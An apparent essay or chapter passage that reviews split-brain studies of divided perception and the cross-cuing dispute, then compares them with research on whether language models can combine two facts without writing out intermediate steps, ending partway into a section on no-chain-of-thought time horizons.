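Many textbooks teach that a split-brain patient can report something on the left only with the left hand, and something on the right only with the right hand or in speech. According to *Conscious unity, split perception* (Oxford University Press), this rule came from qualitative observation, and nobody had measured how strictly it held. The psychologist Yair Pinto and his colleagues tested it in two patients and found that it failed in both. They concluded in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017) that cutting the callosum divides what a patient perceives but does not create two conscious perceivers.

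### Three ways of answering

Scans confirmed that surgeons had cut the whole callosum in both patients, DDC and DDV. According to *One Brain. Two Minds?* (Rosen, 2018), a guide to the dispute for neuroscience teachers, they had the operation as young adults, and Pinto's team tested them at least ten years later. In the first experiment, a stimulus appeared on one side of the dot, and the patients indicated whether they had seen anything and where it was. They answered with the left hand, with the right hand or aloud. They detected the stimulus almost perfectly with all three responses, and they located it with accuracy well above chance.

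To test the textbook rule, Pinto and colleagues looked for an interaction between the side of the stimulus and the kind of response. Write a(s, h) for the percentage of correct answers when the stimulus is on side s and the patient answers with hand h. The interaction is

[a(left, left) − a(left, right)] − [a(right, left) − a(right, right)].

If each hand scores 100% on its own side and 50%, or chance, on the other, the interaction is (100 − 50) − (50 − 100) = 100 points. If objects on the left are simply harder to see, and both hands score 70% there and 90% on the right, the interaction is zero. Pinto and colleagues found no interaction in any of their tasks, and spoken answers followed the same pattern as hand responses.

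The later experiments tested DDC alone. He could compare two stimuli on the same side but not two on opposite sides. He named pictures better when they were on the right and matched them better when they were on the left. These advantages depended on where the picture was, not on how he answered, so he matched pictures on the left better even when he responded aloud or with his right hand. The same was true on trials where he said he was confident, which Pinto and colleagues took as a sign that he was conscious of what he reported.

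In *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017), Pinto, Edward de Haan and Victor Lamme developed these results into a model in which one conscious agent experiences two streams of information that never combine. The patients' own descriptions fit this model. According to *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness?*, by the blogger Neuroskeptic, both said they saw the whole visual field, controlled their whole body and felt no less unified than before the operation.

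By the definition used here, DDC did not have joint access to two shapes on opposite sides, whatever he experienced. But he could apparently respond to either shape alone, in speech or with either hand. If information about a shape on the left can reach the process that produces speech, why can't that process compare it with a shape on the right?

### Could a cue have carried the answer?

Cross-cuing might explain the patients' answers. If the right hemisphere sees a shape and the left hemisphere learns of it through a slight movement, the patient can answer aloud without any single agent perceiving both sides. Pinto and colleagues considered this explanation in their original paper and rejected it, for reasons that Rosen lists.

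They had kept the patients' hands apart, which rules out one hand tapping the other but not a cue from the eyes or face. They also argued that a cue can carry only about one bit, too little for the answers the patients gave. But that limit applies only to a single yes-or-no signal. Several signals can carry more, and so can the timing of one signal, as LB's silent counting suggests.

Another argument against cross-cuing was that DDC's scores differed between the two sides. If cues had given each hemisphere everything the other saw, he should have matched and named pictures equally well on both. His scores suggest that the pictures did not cross in full, but one hemisphere could have done the matching and signalled only its choice. His accuracy would then depend on which hemisphere had seen the picture and not on how he answered, which is the pattern Pinto and colleagues found. This would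 also explain why he failed to compare shapes on opposite sides of the dot, since neither hemisphere could make that comparison alone.

Pinto and colleagues' best evidence came from response times. A coloured circle appeared on one side, and patients responded to its colour with one hand. If a cue had to reach the other hemisphere first, responses should have been slower when the circle and the hand were on opposite sides, but there was no significant difference.

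Lukas Volz and Michael Gazzaniga replied in a 2017 review that Pinto's team had dismissed cross-cuing too quickly. The eye-tracker confirmed that the patient was looking at the dot while the stimulus was on the screen, but nobody monitored his eyes while he answered. A small eye movement to the left then could have signaled to the left hemisphere where the stimulus had been, much as head position seems to have guided Gazzaniga's monkeys.

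Pinto, Lamme and de Haan replied in a letter, *Cross-cueing cannot explain unified control in split-brain patients* (2017). They pointed again to the hand responses, which were no slower when the "wrong" hemisphere had to answer, and argued that cross-cuing could not explain the missing interaction. They also complained that nobody had clearly defined cross-cuing. But they acknowledged that information might have crossed below the cortex.

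### Practised cues and missing reaction times

Volz and colleagues agreed in 2018 that the lack of a definition was a problem, but they did not accept the argument from timing, because DDC and DDV had had many years to practise. They argued that someone walking or driving must avoid an obstacle whichever hemisphere sees it first, so a patient has good reason to learn a fast cue for location. Pinto's group later argued in *Visual integration across fixation* that patients do not need elaborate cues, because ordinary head and eye movements show the whole scene to both hemispheres. Both arguments are guesses about daily life, and neither establishes how fast a practised cue would be.

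A non-significant difference is also weak evidence that there was no delay at all, as LB's quick odd-or-even judgments suggested. Pinto and colleagues reported no reaction times for the spoken answers. Volz and colleagues considered this a serious omission because earlier researchers had found a delay in LB's and CC's spoken answers. A similar delay in DDC would have been strong evidence that the information took an indirect route, though not that the route ran through his behaviour.

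Because they thought a small movement signals place more easily than identity, Volz and colleagues also predicted that cross-cuing would let the "wrong" hemisphere report a stimulus's location but not its identity. They said that Pinto and colleagues had found exactly this. But Pinto and colleagues reported in the summary of their 2017 paper that the patients recognized identity, location and orientation well above chance with every kind of response. DDC named pictures on the left much less well than pictures on the right, and Volz and colleagues may have counted this as a failure to report identity. If his naming on the left was still well above chance, though, the prediction failed as they had worded it.

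A better prediction would consider how many answers are possible and whether the hemispheres have a code for them. "Left or right" and "circle or square" each take one bit to signal. Location is easier to signal because the eyes naturally turn towards things, so a single glance can indicate any of many positions without the patient having to learn a code. A picture would need a learned code or a search through a list, so cross-cuing explains the naming of a few familiar shapes much better than the naming of unexpected pictures.

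### Explanations that need no cue

Information might instead have crossed inside the brain, below the cortex. In another 2018 letter, Michael Corballis and colleagues argued that both sides had paid too much attention to cross-cuing. As Rosen explains, they proposed a route through the midbrain, where a small bundle of fibres joins the two superior colliculi. From there, the route runs through the pulvinar nuclei to the parietal lobes. Some information does seem to cross below the cortex, since Holtzman and others found in 1981 that patients could use spatial information from both sides to direct their attention. But Holtzman's team distinguished this from the information patients use to locate something explicitly, so their result does not fully explain how DDC and DDV could report positions aloud.

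The hand responses might not have required any transfer. If the right hemisphere can guide the right arm well enough to point, the hemisphere that saw the stimulus could also have produced the response. This would explain why responses were no slower with the hand opposite the stimulus than with the hand on the same side. Pinto's group objects that there is very little evidence that a hemisphere can control the arm on its own side finely enough for pointing, and the spoken answers would still need another mechanism.

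### When could cross-cuing be ruled out?

Volz and colleagues describe cues that an observer cannot see and that may be nearly as fast as a direct response. If defenders of cross-cuing may also assume that a cue can use any muscle and carry any amount of information, no behavioural result could count against the hypothesis, because they could attribute correct answers to the cue and wrong answers to the patient not having learned it yet.

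The hypothesis becomes testable once its defenders commit to a limit. Suppose that a cue can take m distinguishable forms and that the stimulus is one of n equally likely items. The hemisphere that receives the cue can then give at most m different answers, so its accuracy cannot exceed

m / n, or 100% if m ≥ n.

A one-bit cue has two forms, so a patient relying on it could score perfectly with two shapes but no higher than 25% with eight. If he named 90% of a hundred unpredictable pictures, the cue would need at least 90 forms, and a frown or a glance would no longer plausibly explain his score. But the same limit applies to a signal inside the brain, so a high score could rule out a weak cue without showing which route the information took.

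To find the route, researchers have to record the suspected cue or block it. Volz and colleagues recommend recording eye movements, muscle activity and brain activity throughout the experiment. If a muscle carries the cue, its activity should vary with what the right hemisphere saw, and should do so before the left hemisphere answers. Preventing the movement should then lower the score. If it did not, a defender of the cross-cuing hypothesis could suggest another muscle, but the hypothesis would become less plausible each time such a suggestion failed.

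### DDC's delayed comparison

In 2023 Pinto's group tried to explain why DDC could report each side but not compare the two. They suspected that he relied on an automatic kind of comparison that the surgery had destroyed. He was only guessing when two shapes appeared on opposite sides, yet he was highly confident on 52% of those trials, against 21% when both shapes were on one side. He therefore had no reason to try another method, so the researchers designed a task that forced him to deal with the two sides one at a time.

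A square or circle appeared on one side for 0.12 seconds. DDC then looked at the dot until the experimenter pressed a key, and a question mark or an X appeared on the same side or the other. He had to say "X" if it was an X and name the earlier shape if it was a question mark. He was right on 80.8% of trials when the two items appeared on opposite sides, and on 74.2% when they appeared on the same side. He still could not compare the same items when they appeared at the same time on opposite sides.

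Suppose DDC's left hemisphere gave all the answers and knew only what had appeared on the right. When that was the second item, it would get every X trial right and have to guess the shape on the others, for a score of 75%. When it was the shape, the hemisphere would not know whether to name the shape or say "X", and could do no better than 50%. The two cases were equally common, so it could average at most 62.5%. DDC scored 80.8%, well above this, which is good evidence that some information passed between his hemispheres.

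His memory for the first shape was poorer than the overall scores suggest. On question-mark trials, he was right 68.7% of the time when the items were on opposite sides and 58.7% when they were on the same side. Someone who had noticed the question mark but forgotten the shape would still get 50% by guessing, so it is hard to accept the paper's description of his recollection as almost perfect.

Pinto's group proposes that the transfer used a slow, deliberate route, perhaps below the cortex, which carries something like the concept or name of a circle. But the task required only one bit to pass in either direction, and the patient had time to send it during the wait between the two items. The eye-tracker checked his gaze around each display, but nothing prevented slight movements of his face or tongue during the wait.

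The researchers think cross-cuing is unlikely because the answering hemisphere would need to prompt the other on half the trials, and DDC would have noticed himself doing this. They also cite an earlier patient, with a partly cut callosum, who failed a delayed matching task, so a delay alone may not be enough to allow cross-cuing. The first argument is less convincing, since the hemisphere that saw the first item could signal it every time without a prompt. The researchers accept that they cannot rule out complex cross-cuing.

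### What the two sides agreed on in 2020

In the 2020 review they wrote with de Haan and others, Pinto, Lamme, Volz and Hillyard agreed that the surgery divides perception more than it divides responding. The review cites an earlier experiment in which patients saw a face made from two different half-faces, one on each side of the dot. Patients mostly went by the half on the right when they had to name the face, but when they had to find a matching face, they mostly went by the half on the left, whichever hand they used.

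The review also reinterprets the classic reports in which patients said that they had seen "nothing" on the left. These patients may have meant that they could not identify or name what they had seen. This would remove part of the conflict with Pinto's detection results, but not the disagreement over how the answers crossed. The authors list transfer below the cortex, same-side hand control and cross-cuing as possible explanations, and a patient could use all three. They suggest that the hemispheres communicate poorly soon after surgery and that patients then learn to use whatever routes remain.

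They disagreed about how many conscious agents a patient has. Volz and colleagues had argued for two streams of consciousness, partly because patients found a target about twice as fast when the display was divided between the hemispheres, while people with an intact callosum gained nothing. This result is good evidence that the hemispheres can search independently, but it does not show whether a patient has one agent or two, because Pinto's model also has two separate streams of perception.

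The review proposes a more direct test. A patient would freely choose one of four options and show the choice by imagining a particular activity, which researchers would try to decode from each hemisphere separately. Two independent choosers with no shared preferences would agree on about 25% of trials, so agreement near that rate would be strong evidence against a single agent. A higher rate would be harder to interpret, because two hemispheres with the same past might prefer the same option, or one might cue the other.

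### Patients tested soon after surgery

A group led from Santa Barbara and Cologne has since tested new patients at a clinic in Bielefeld, Germany. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compares three patients with a complete cut, tested 6 to 34 months after surgery, with a patient called BT, who had kept about a centimetre of fibres at the back of the callosum. UC Santa Barbara reported that BT's surgeon had meant to cut everything but stopped because a nearby artery was becoming congested.

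The patients with a complete cut showed the classic division. In one test, the experimenter touched a finger of a blindfolded patient, who had to indicate the same spot with the thumb of the same hand or the other. One patient, TJ, was right on all 26 trials with the same hand but on only 4 of 30 with the other. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. When she held an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing.

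BT was right on all ten trials between hands. In a joint-access test, he judged correctly on 9 of 10 trials whether the experimenter was holding up the same number of fingers on both sides. Tyler Santander and colleagues report brain scans consistent with these results in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025). A small internal path may be enough for joint access, at least several years after surgery.

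Some other results rest on very few trials. Patient NR named three of five objects in his left hand, which Bekir and colleagues count as chance because they set chance at one in five. That figure is right only if he knew which five objects to expect. If he did not, guessing would rarely produce a correct name, and three successes would suggest that some information had reached his speaking hemisphere.

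Bekir and colleagues suggest that cross-cuing may explain why Pinto's patients did so much better than theirs. TJ's result counts against the idea that location is always easy to signal, since she only had to report where she had been touched. But she was blindfolded and had less than three years to learn a cue, compared with at least ten for DDC and DDV. A slow strengthening of the paths below the cortex could also explain the difference. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing TJ again after several years. If she had improved through cross-cuing, blocking the cue should reduce her performance to chance.

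The most direct comparison so far comes from a conference session, the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026). Michael Miller of the Santa Barbara group reported that some of the German patients had done a computerized version of Pinto's task while an eye-tracker monitored their gaze, and that they showed no sign of unified control. His summary gives no scores. The new study differed from Pinto's in both the patients and the monitoring of their eyes, so it cannot show which of these changed the result. Testing DDC with his gaze held still while he answers would be more informative. At the same session, de Haan again argued that a patient may have one conscious agent, but more cautiously, saying that the surgery "does not necessarily" create two.

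Brain recordings alone may not settle the question. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026), in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, scanned eight patients, six of them with a complete cut, at rest and while they watched films. Activity in the two hemispheres became more synchronized during the films, including beyond the sensory and motor areas. Both hemispheres received input from the same film, which can synchronize them even if neither sends the other anything. To show that one hemisphere informed the other, researchers therefore need to give them different information and test whether information given to one appears in the other.

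## Models that combine two learned facts only when they write the steps

Some language models can correctly state each of two facts they have learned, but cannot answer a question that needs both unless they first write down the item that links them. This is much like a split-brain patient who can name a picture only after drawing it. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) produced this pattern in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* using invented facts, which could not have been in any model's earlier training data.

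### Invented couples and their birthplaces

The researchers made up 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. They taught the facts to Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o by fine-tuning, which means training a model further after pretraining, its initial training on a very large body of text.

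For 450 of the triplets, the training data included both single facts and the two-step question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" Balesni and colleagues trained the models to answer this question both immediately and with the steps written out. For the other 243 triplets, the models saw only the single facts, in separate examples, and the two-step questions were kept for the test. The researchers worded every question 30 ways to help the models learn the facts and not just particular sentences. This came to 68,580 training examples.

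All four models recalled the single facts. They answered the new two-step questions well when they wrote out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

A system can have partial information about an answer and still get it wrong, as NG's consistently swapped letters showed. Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the probability Llama and Qwen gave to the correct city. It was about the same as for cities picked at random from the other test answers, so there was no sign that the models had even partial information about the correct one.

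Suppose Russ and Hay are one of the 243 test couples. To answer immediately, the model has to get from "Russ's spouse" to Hay, and from Hay to his or her birth city, Showing, before it writes its first word. The question doesn't mention Hay. If the model may write the steps, it can begin with "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in". It needs only the first fact to write "Hay". This relay through outputs makes the name part of the model's input, as it was in the training question "In which city was Hay born?", so the model then has to recall only the second fact.

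Writing the steps also gives the model extra forward passes before it answers, which might help regardless of what it writes. Experiments with filler text can test this separately. The models also needed practice at combining facts in writing. When Balesni and colleagues left the written examples out of Llama's training, it recalled the single facts about as well as before but became much worse at combining them.

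### Two attempts to restore immediate answers

A model can use "Hay" to look up a birthplace only if the layers that store the birthplace come after those that store the marriage, and fine-tuning might have stored some facts in the wrong order. This could not explain the whole failure, because if the facts had ended up in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order and about half of the immediate answers should be correct.

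Balesni and colleagues tested the idea anyway. They trained roughly the first twelve of Llama's 32 layers on the marriages, the next twelve on the birthplaces, and then all the layers on two-step questions. They went through this sequence twice, but immediate answers remained close to chance.

Their other attempt was to make the model find the linking item internally. They added a training signal at layer 10, at the last word of a description such as "Russ's spouse". One version rewarded the model when the hidden state there predicted the spouse's name. The other rewarded it when the hidden state resembled the model's input vector for that name. Neither version improved immediate answers.

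This second result cannot show whether having the linking item in place would have been enough, because the model learned to satisfy the signal only on the training questions. On the test questions, its hidden states barely reflected the spouse's name. It had apparently memorized the right names for the couples in training without learning to look up anyone else's spouse.

### When immediate answers succeed

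Other results in the same paper are inconsistent with a disconnected system. When both facts about a couple were in the same training document, Llama answered some two-step questions correctly and immediately. Adding other details about the couple between the two facts made little difference. Adding facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and adding facts about ten reduced it to chance, although Llama still gave the correct city a higher probability than a random one. Without fine-tuning, Llama also gave some correct immediate answers when the prompt included the two facts among facts about ten other couples.

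A model could sometimes answer correctly without writing the steps even when it had learned the two facts separately, as long as one came from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama invented facts that connected fictional people to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked about the real thing without naming it, as in "Who created Nadia's favourite programming language?" Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it immediately answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly. A model that combined every pair of facts it recalled would have scored about 65%.

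Some of the 20% must have been guesses. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, asked Llama 1,380 questions from this benchmark before teaching it anything about the fictional people, and it got 8% right. After ordinary fine-tuning, it got 17% right. The gain is modest but too large to be luck over so many questions.

Cutting the callosum blocks most detailed content from passing between the hemispheres, whatever the patient has learned. In Llama, the same layers can combine one pair of facts but not another, depending on how the model learned them. Llama's failure with the 243 couples therefore does not show that its design lacks a path for combining two facts.

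### Answers from memory

Models that succeed with shared documents may not be combining facts. Balesni and colleagues point out that if Russ, Hay and Showing appear in one document, training can link Russ directly to Showing. The model can then answer the two-step question from memory without using Hay. Counting this as joint access would overstate the model's ability to combine facts, while concluding from the 243 couples that models cannot combine facts without writing would understate it.

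The risk is greater with real facts, because nobody outside the companies can search the full training text of most models. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The linking item is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But a model might give this answer without using the year, because her name often appears near "United States" or because the United States is a good guess for any question about a host country.

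Yang and colleagues built a test that excludes both shortcuts as far as possible. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and dropped every question whose subject and answer appeared together in any of them. They also asked each question with the subject removed ("the year the person was born") and dropped those the model still answered correctly. They counted only questions where the model could give each fact separately, and excluded answers in which it wrote the linking item.

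GPT-4o answered 7.6% of the remaining questions correctly when it had to answer immediately, and 92.8% when it could write the steps. On a similar set of questions without these precautions, the models' immediate scores were about three times as high on average. Yang and colleagues also found that for 85% of the two-step questions in an earlier collection about celebrities, the subject and answer appeared together in a single large public corpus. A correct answer to those questions is therefore poor evidence that a model combined facts, although this does not prove that any model used the shortcut.

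The 7.6% figure depends heavily on the mix of questions, since 6,975 of the 7,232 questions used a year as the linking item and only 166 used a country. GPT-4o's immediate answers were right 5.7% of the time when the linking item was a year and 84.5% of the time when it was a country. These results are for models from 2024, and some newer models do much better at immediate answers.

For one model, OLMo 7B, Yang and colleagues could check the entire training text in order. They found 13 questions that the model answered immediately at some point in training, although the subject and answer had never appeared together. In 12 of these cases, it learned the single facts first and the combination later. The cases are few but hard to attribute to memorized answers.

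A model may be able to use a shortcut even when a question appears nowhere in its training text. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained small models on single facts only. The models failed on two-step questions until the researchers added training examples that only required repeating the linking item. The models could then answer two-step questions they had never seen.

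To find out how, Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified model with one layer, in which every token x of the question adds a fixed amount W(x, c) to the score of each possible answer c:

score(c) = Σₓ W(x, c).

When the question is about Russ, the tokens for "spouse" and "born" can raise the scores of cities in general, but they would add the same amounts for any other person. Only W(Russ, Showing) can favour Showing over other cities. The model therefore has a direct link from Russ to Showing, although no training example contained both. Training has already combined the two facts, and the model answers without looking up Hay.

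Lin and colleagues report that correct two-step answers in larger fine-tuned models are also associated with a direct link of this kind. If so, a model can immediately give a correct and entirely new answer without having the two facts available together at that moment. To rule this out, researchers have to intervene on the linking item inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

### Why the second step fails

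Balesni and colleagues suspected that the problem arose because the linking item plays a different role in each fact. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains a model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning that Hay was born in Showing trains it to respond to "Hay" as an input. A hidden state that is good for producing the name may be useless for looking up a fact about the person.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain this in more detail in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. Every fact appeared on its own in the training data, but only 95% could also appear in two-step examples. They then tested the model on new two-step questions covering every combination of facts from the 95% and the held-out 5%. The model learned to answer when only the first fact was held out, though this took longer, but it stayed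 near chance whenever the second fact was held out.

By layer 5, the hidden states in a two-step question already encoded the linking item, so the first step worked and the failure came in the layers above. When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn that result into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that this last stage was so simple that a linear function could predict the final hidden state almost perfectly from the one at layer 5. In a two-step question, the upper layers receive the linking item instead of the answer and must look up a second fact. They had learned to do this only for facts that had served as the second step in training.

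This explains why writing out the steps helps. The lower layers can look up Hay's birthplace, but by the time the model has identified Hay, the computation has already passed them. Once the model writes "Hay", the name returns to the lower layers as input, and they can look up the birthplace as they did in training.

Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the model. They ran one block of four layers twice, so that the linking item returned to the same layers without becoming text. This looped model answered 97% of questions correctly when only the second fact was unpractised, and 84% when both were. With facts in natural language, the scores were 79% and 66%. They also improved the ordinary model substantially by training its upper layers on the unpractised facts, presented as hidden states, even though this training included no two-step questions.

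The explanation fits both main results from Balesni and colleagues. Hay's birthplace had never served as a second step in training, so immediate answers failed. The creator of Scala may well have served as one in the pretraining text, which would explain why Llama could sometimes use that fact with a new person. The explanation may also account for the high scores Yang and colleagues saw for countries, since people often write about a country's features through a person or place that belongs to it.

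*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí et al., 2026) found a similar limit in small models, using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Some of these people never appeared in text that combined facts. The models recalled up to 97% of single facts about them but got only 1% or 2% of two-step questions about them right. For people who had appeared in such text, the best score was 76%, but this required text that left out the linking item. When the text always named that item, the models got only about 2% right when answering immediately, so seeing the steps written out did not teach them to answer without writing the steps.

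Practice cannot be the whole explanation, though, because models get immediate answers wrong even when the second fact is well known. Shi taught several models changed facts about real people and things, for example that Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, and then asked for the official language of her country. After ordinary fine-tuning, one model answered "Latvia". Between 25% and 56% of the wrong answers to such questions also named the linking item. The linking item could evidently reach the output without triggering the second lookup.

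Shi then replaced the model's hidden state at the description of the linking item with its hidden state from reading the item's name in a plain sentence. In Qwen 2.5, this raised the share of immediate answers that were correct from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 54%. So the model could carry out the second step, but fine-tuning had left the linking item in a form it could not use.

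A training method that corrected the form raised Llama's score on the questions about fictional people from 17% to 49%. Llama scored 67% when the questions named the real thing directly. In Shi's tests, the two training signals that Balesni and colleagues had tried produced scores between 16% and 22%, which suggests that those signals targeted the wrong kind of hidden state.

Shi also ran the intervention in reverse. In models trained with the new method, restoring the hidden state for the old linking item cut correct answers from just over 50% to between 12% and 31%. This change would not have affected a direct link from subject to answer, so most of the correct answers depended on the linking item.

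Shi concludes that the second step is intact, while Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is missing. Both can be right, because Shi's second facts came from pretraining, while the second facts that failed in Zhang and colleagues' model had never been used as a second step. An immediate answer can fail because the linking item has the wrong form or because the later layers cannot look up the second fact. Both problems may have occurred with the 243 couples.

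Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, come closest to imitating written reasoning inside a model. They also ran the same layers twice, but compared two ways of passing the linking item to the second run. When they passed it as a word's usual input vector, accuracy on questions with unpractised linking items was about 99%. When they passed it as a hidden state, accuracy was about 2%, even though the first run had identified the linking item almost every time.

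Zhang and colleagues' looped model succeeded with hidden states. It had about seven two-step training examples for every practised fact, compared with two in Zhang and Chen's experiment, and Zhang and Chen note that looped models can do better with more such examples. A model may therefore need the least practice to use a word's own vector, and writing the word always supplies that vector.

The success in Zhang and Chen's experiment also depended on how they trained the model. They had trained it to predict only the answers. When they trained it to predict every word, as developers train ordinary language models, accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49%, although the model still recalled both single facts.

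### Facts in the weights and contents in the prompt

These experiments mostly concern facts that a model stores in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model could retrieve such a fact, but does not have it available until something triggers the lookup. When a model fails to say where Russ's spouse was born, it may have failed to retrieve the birthplace. If so, the failure is little evidence about whether the model could combine two contents that it already had available.

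A split-brain patient who sees one digit on each side of the dot is in a different position, because both digits are present in the brain and the question is whether the patient can use them together. The closest equivalent for a language model is a prompt that states both pieces of information. Attention can then retrieve each one from the text, so the model does not need to have learned either. Most joint-access tests for language models take this form.

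*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains how a three-layer model does this. Suppose the prompt contains "Russ → Hay" and "Hay → Showing" and ends with "Russ". The first layer copies the name on the left of each arrow into the position of the name on the right, so the position of the first "Hay" now also carries "Russ". The second layer matches the final "Russ" to that position and retrieves "Hay" from it. The third layer uses "Hay" in the same way to retrieve "Showing". The model writes nothing between these steps. Skipping the parts of the network outside attention, where researchers think models store most facts, made almost no difference.

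But models have to learn this procedure too. Guo and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B could answer such questions when the prompt contained only the relevant facts, but guessed between the possible answers when it also contained a second, irrelevant chain of facts. A small amount of fine-tuning fixed this.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports an even simpler test, with seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question. The best models in the study, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, scored only about 50%, compared with a third for guessing. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

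Low scores on a test in the prompt are therefore also ambiguous. The contents may be accessible to the same layers even though the model has not yet learned to combine them. A little fine-tuning was enough for Guo and colleagues' models to do so, which suggests that they had this problem. By contrast, practice can teach new cues to a patient whose callosum has been fully cut, but it cannot restore the missing fibres.

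## Models that combine two contents without writing either down

A model cannot be relaying information through its outputs if it has written nothing that could carry one content to the other. Researchers can arrange this by requiring the answer at once, or by having the model write an unrelated sentence while it works on the problem. An experimenter might similarly have asked LB to recite a nursery rhyme so that he could not count under his breath. If the text stays the same whatever the hidden content is, it carries no information about that content, so a model that depended on it could do no better than guess.

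### Answers with nothing written first

A set of questions from January 2026 tests immediate answers using facts that models know from pretraining. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. He died at 86 and element 86 is radon, so the link is 86, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Other questions use a number to identify a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or the winner of a Nobel Prize or an Oscar in the year 1900 plus that number. A third step may be to give the state's motto or the winner's year of birth. The model had to start with the answer, and a response that began with a phrase such as "The winner in 1974 was" counted as wrong.

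Each kind of question had so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. Memorization is also an unlikely explanation, because few texts would connect Tesla with radon, although nobody checked this set by searching training text, as Yang and colleagues did with theirs. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 recalled 99.7% of the single facts and answered 96.8% of the questions correctly when it could write out its reasoning, so lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle.

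Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave correct immediate answers to 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones. Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. Scores also depended on the choice of facts. On two-step questions using a selection of better-known facts, Opus 4 rose to 52%, while Gemini fell slightly, to 53%.

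Gemini and Opus 4 got these scores with filler text, a count from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. The count includes the linking number, and a model might recognize 86 there more easily than it could produce 86 itself, just as LB could name a digit once his silent count had reached it. But this cannot explain most of the successes, because Gemini still answered 46% of the two-step questions and 18% of the three-step ones without the count. Repeating the question, which adds no new numbers, also helped other models about as much as counting did.

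Another doubt applies to Gemini, because users cannot switch off its reasoning. The experimenter discouraged reasoning by including 20 examples of immediate answers in the prompt and writing the start of each response for the model, and marked any response containing reasoning as wrong. Gemini might still have reasoned without showing it in the response. The experimenter estimated a little under a 10% chance that such hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores. Gemini's failure on four-step questions makes this less likely, since hidden reasoning should have helped there as well. Responses also had a limit of 20 tokens, and raising the limit made little difference.

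Opus 4.5 did far better when the prompt supplied the facts. The prompt included a table for each step, such as a list of Nobel laureates by year, and repeated the tables and the question. Opus 4.5 answered all the two-step and three-step questions and more than 75% of the four-step ones. This task requires only a series of exact matches, but it is closer to the split-brain tests because the prompt contains all the contents to be combined.

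### Adding two recalled numbers

Adding two recalled facts resembles the digit test for split-brain patients even more closely. For example, the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died is 92 + 76 = 168. Neither fact depends on the other, so a model can recall both in the same layers and has to combine them only once. In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao, who expected models to keep struggling with such combinations, proposed this sum as a test for the next three years. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly all 128 times. But the question had been public for almost three years, and it may have been in their training data along with its answer.

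New sums are better evidence. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of them right when the prompt repeated the problem five times, and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% right with filler text. Both models kept most of their accuracy without this extra text. Gemini scored 86.7% without filler, and Opus scored 64.7% with no repeats and no examples. A model that had found only the atomic number would have to guess among dozens of plausible ages, so most of the correct answers must have depended on both facts. The Opus result is more secure because it does not raise the doubt about hidden reasoning.

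The models did much worse when they had to use the sum in a further step. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, Opus 4.5 fell to 7.3% and Gemini to 36.0%. Opus 4.5 can almost always name an element from its atomic number, so it probably computed the sum in too late a layer to look up the element. Writing the sum down would have returned it to the first layer, leaving only the lookup. A model can therefore have joint access to two facts and still need to relay the result through its output before it can take the next step.

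With six facts to add, Gemini came within 10 of the correct total on 75% of questions, although half of the totals were above 288. An answer that close is very unlikely unless most of the six numbers contributed to it, so counting only exact answers understates how much the model combined.

### How much newer models can do without writing

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), measured immediate answers more broadly, in a project led from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. ("No-CoT" means without chain of thought, or written reasoning.) With their colleagues, they gave 43 sets of tasks to 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and compared each model's success with the time people need for the same tasks. They fitted a curve of the form

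P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(log t − log h))),

where P(t) is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when t = h, and h is called its time horizon.

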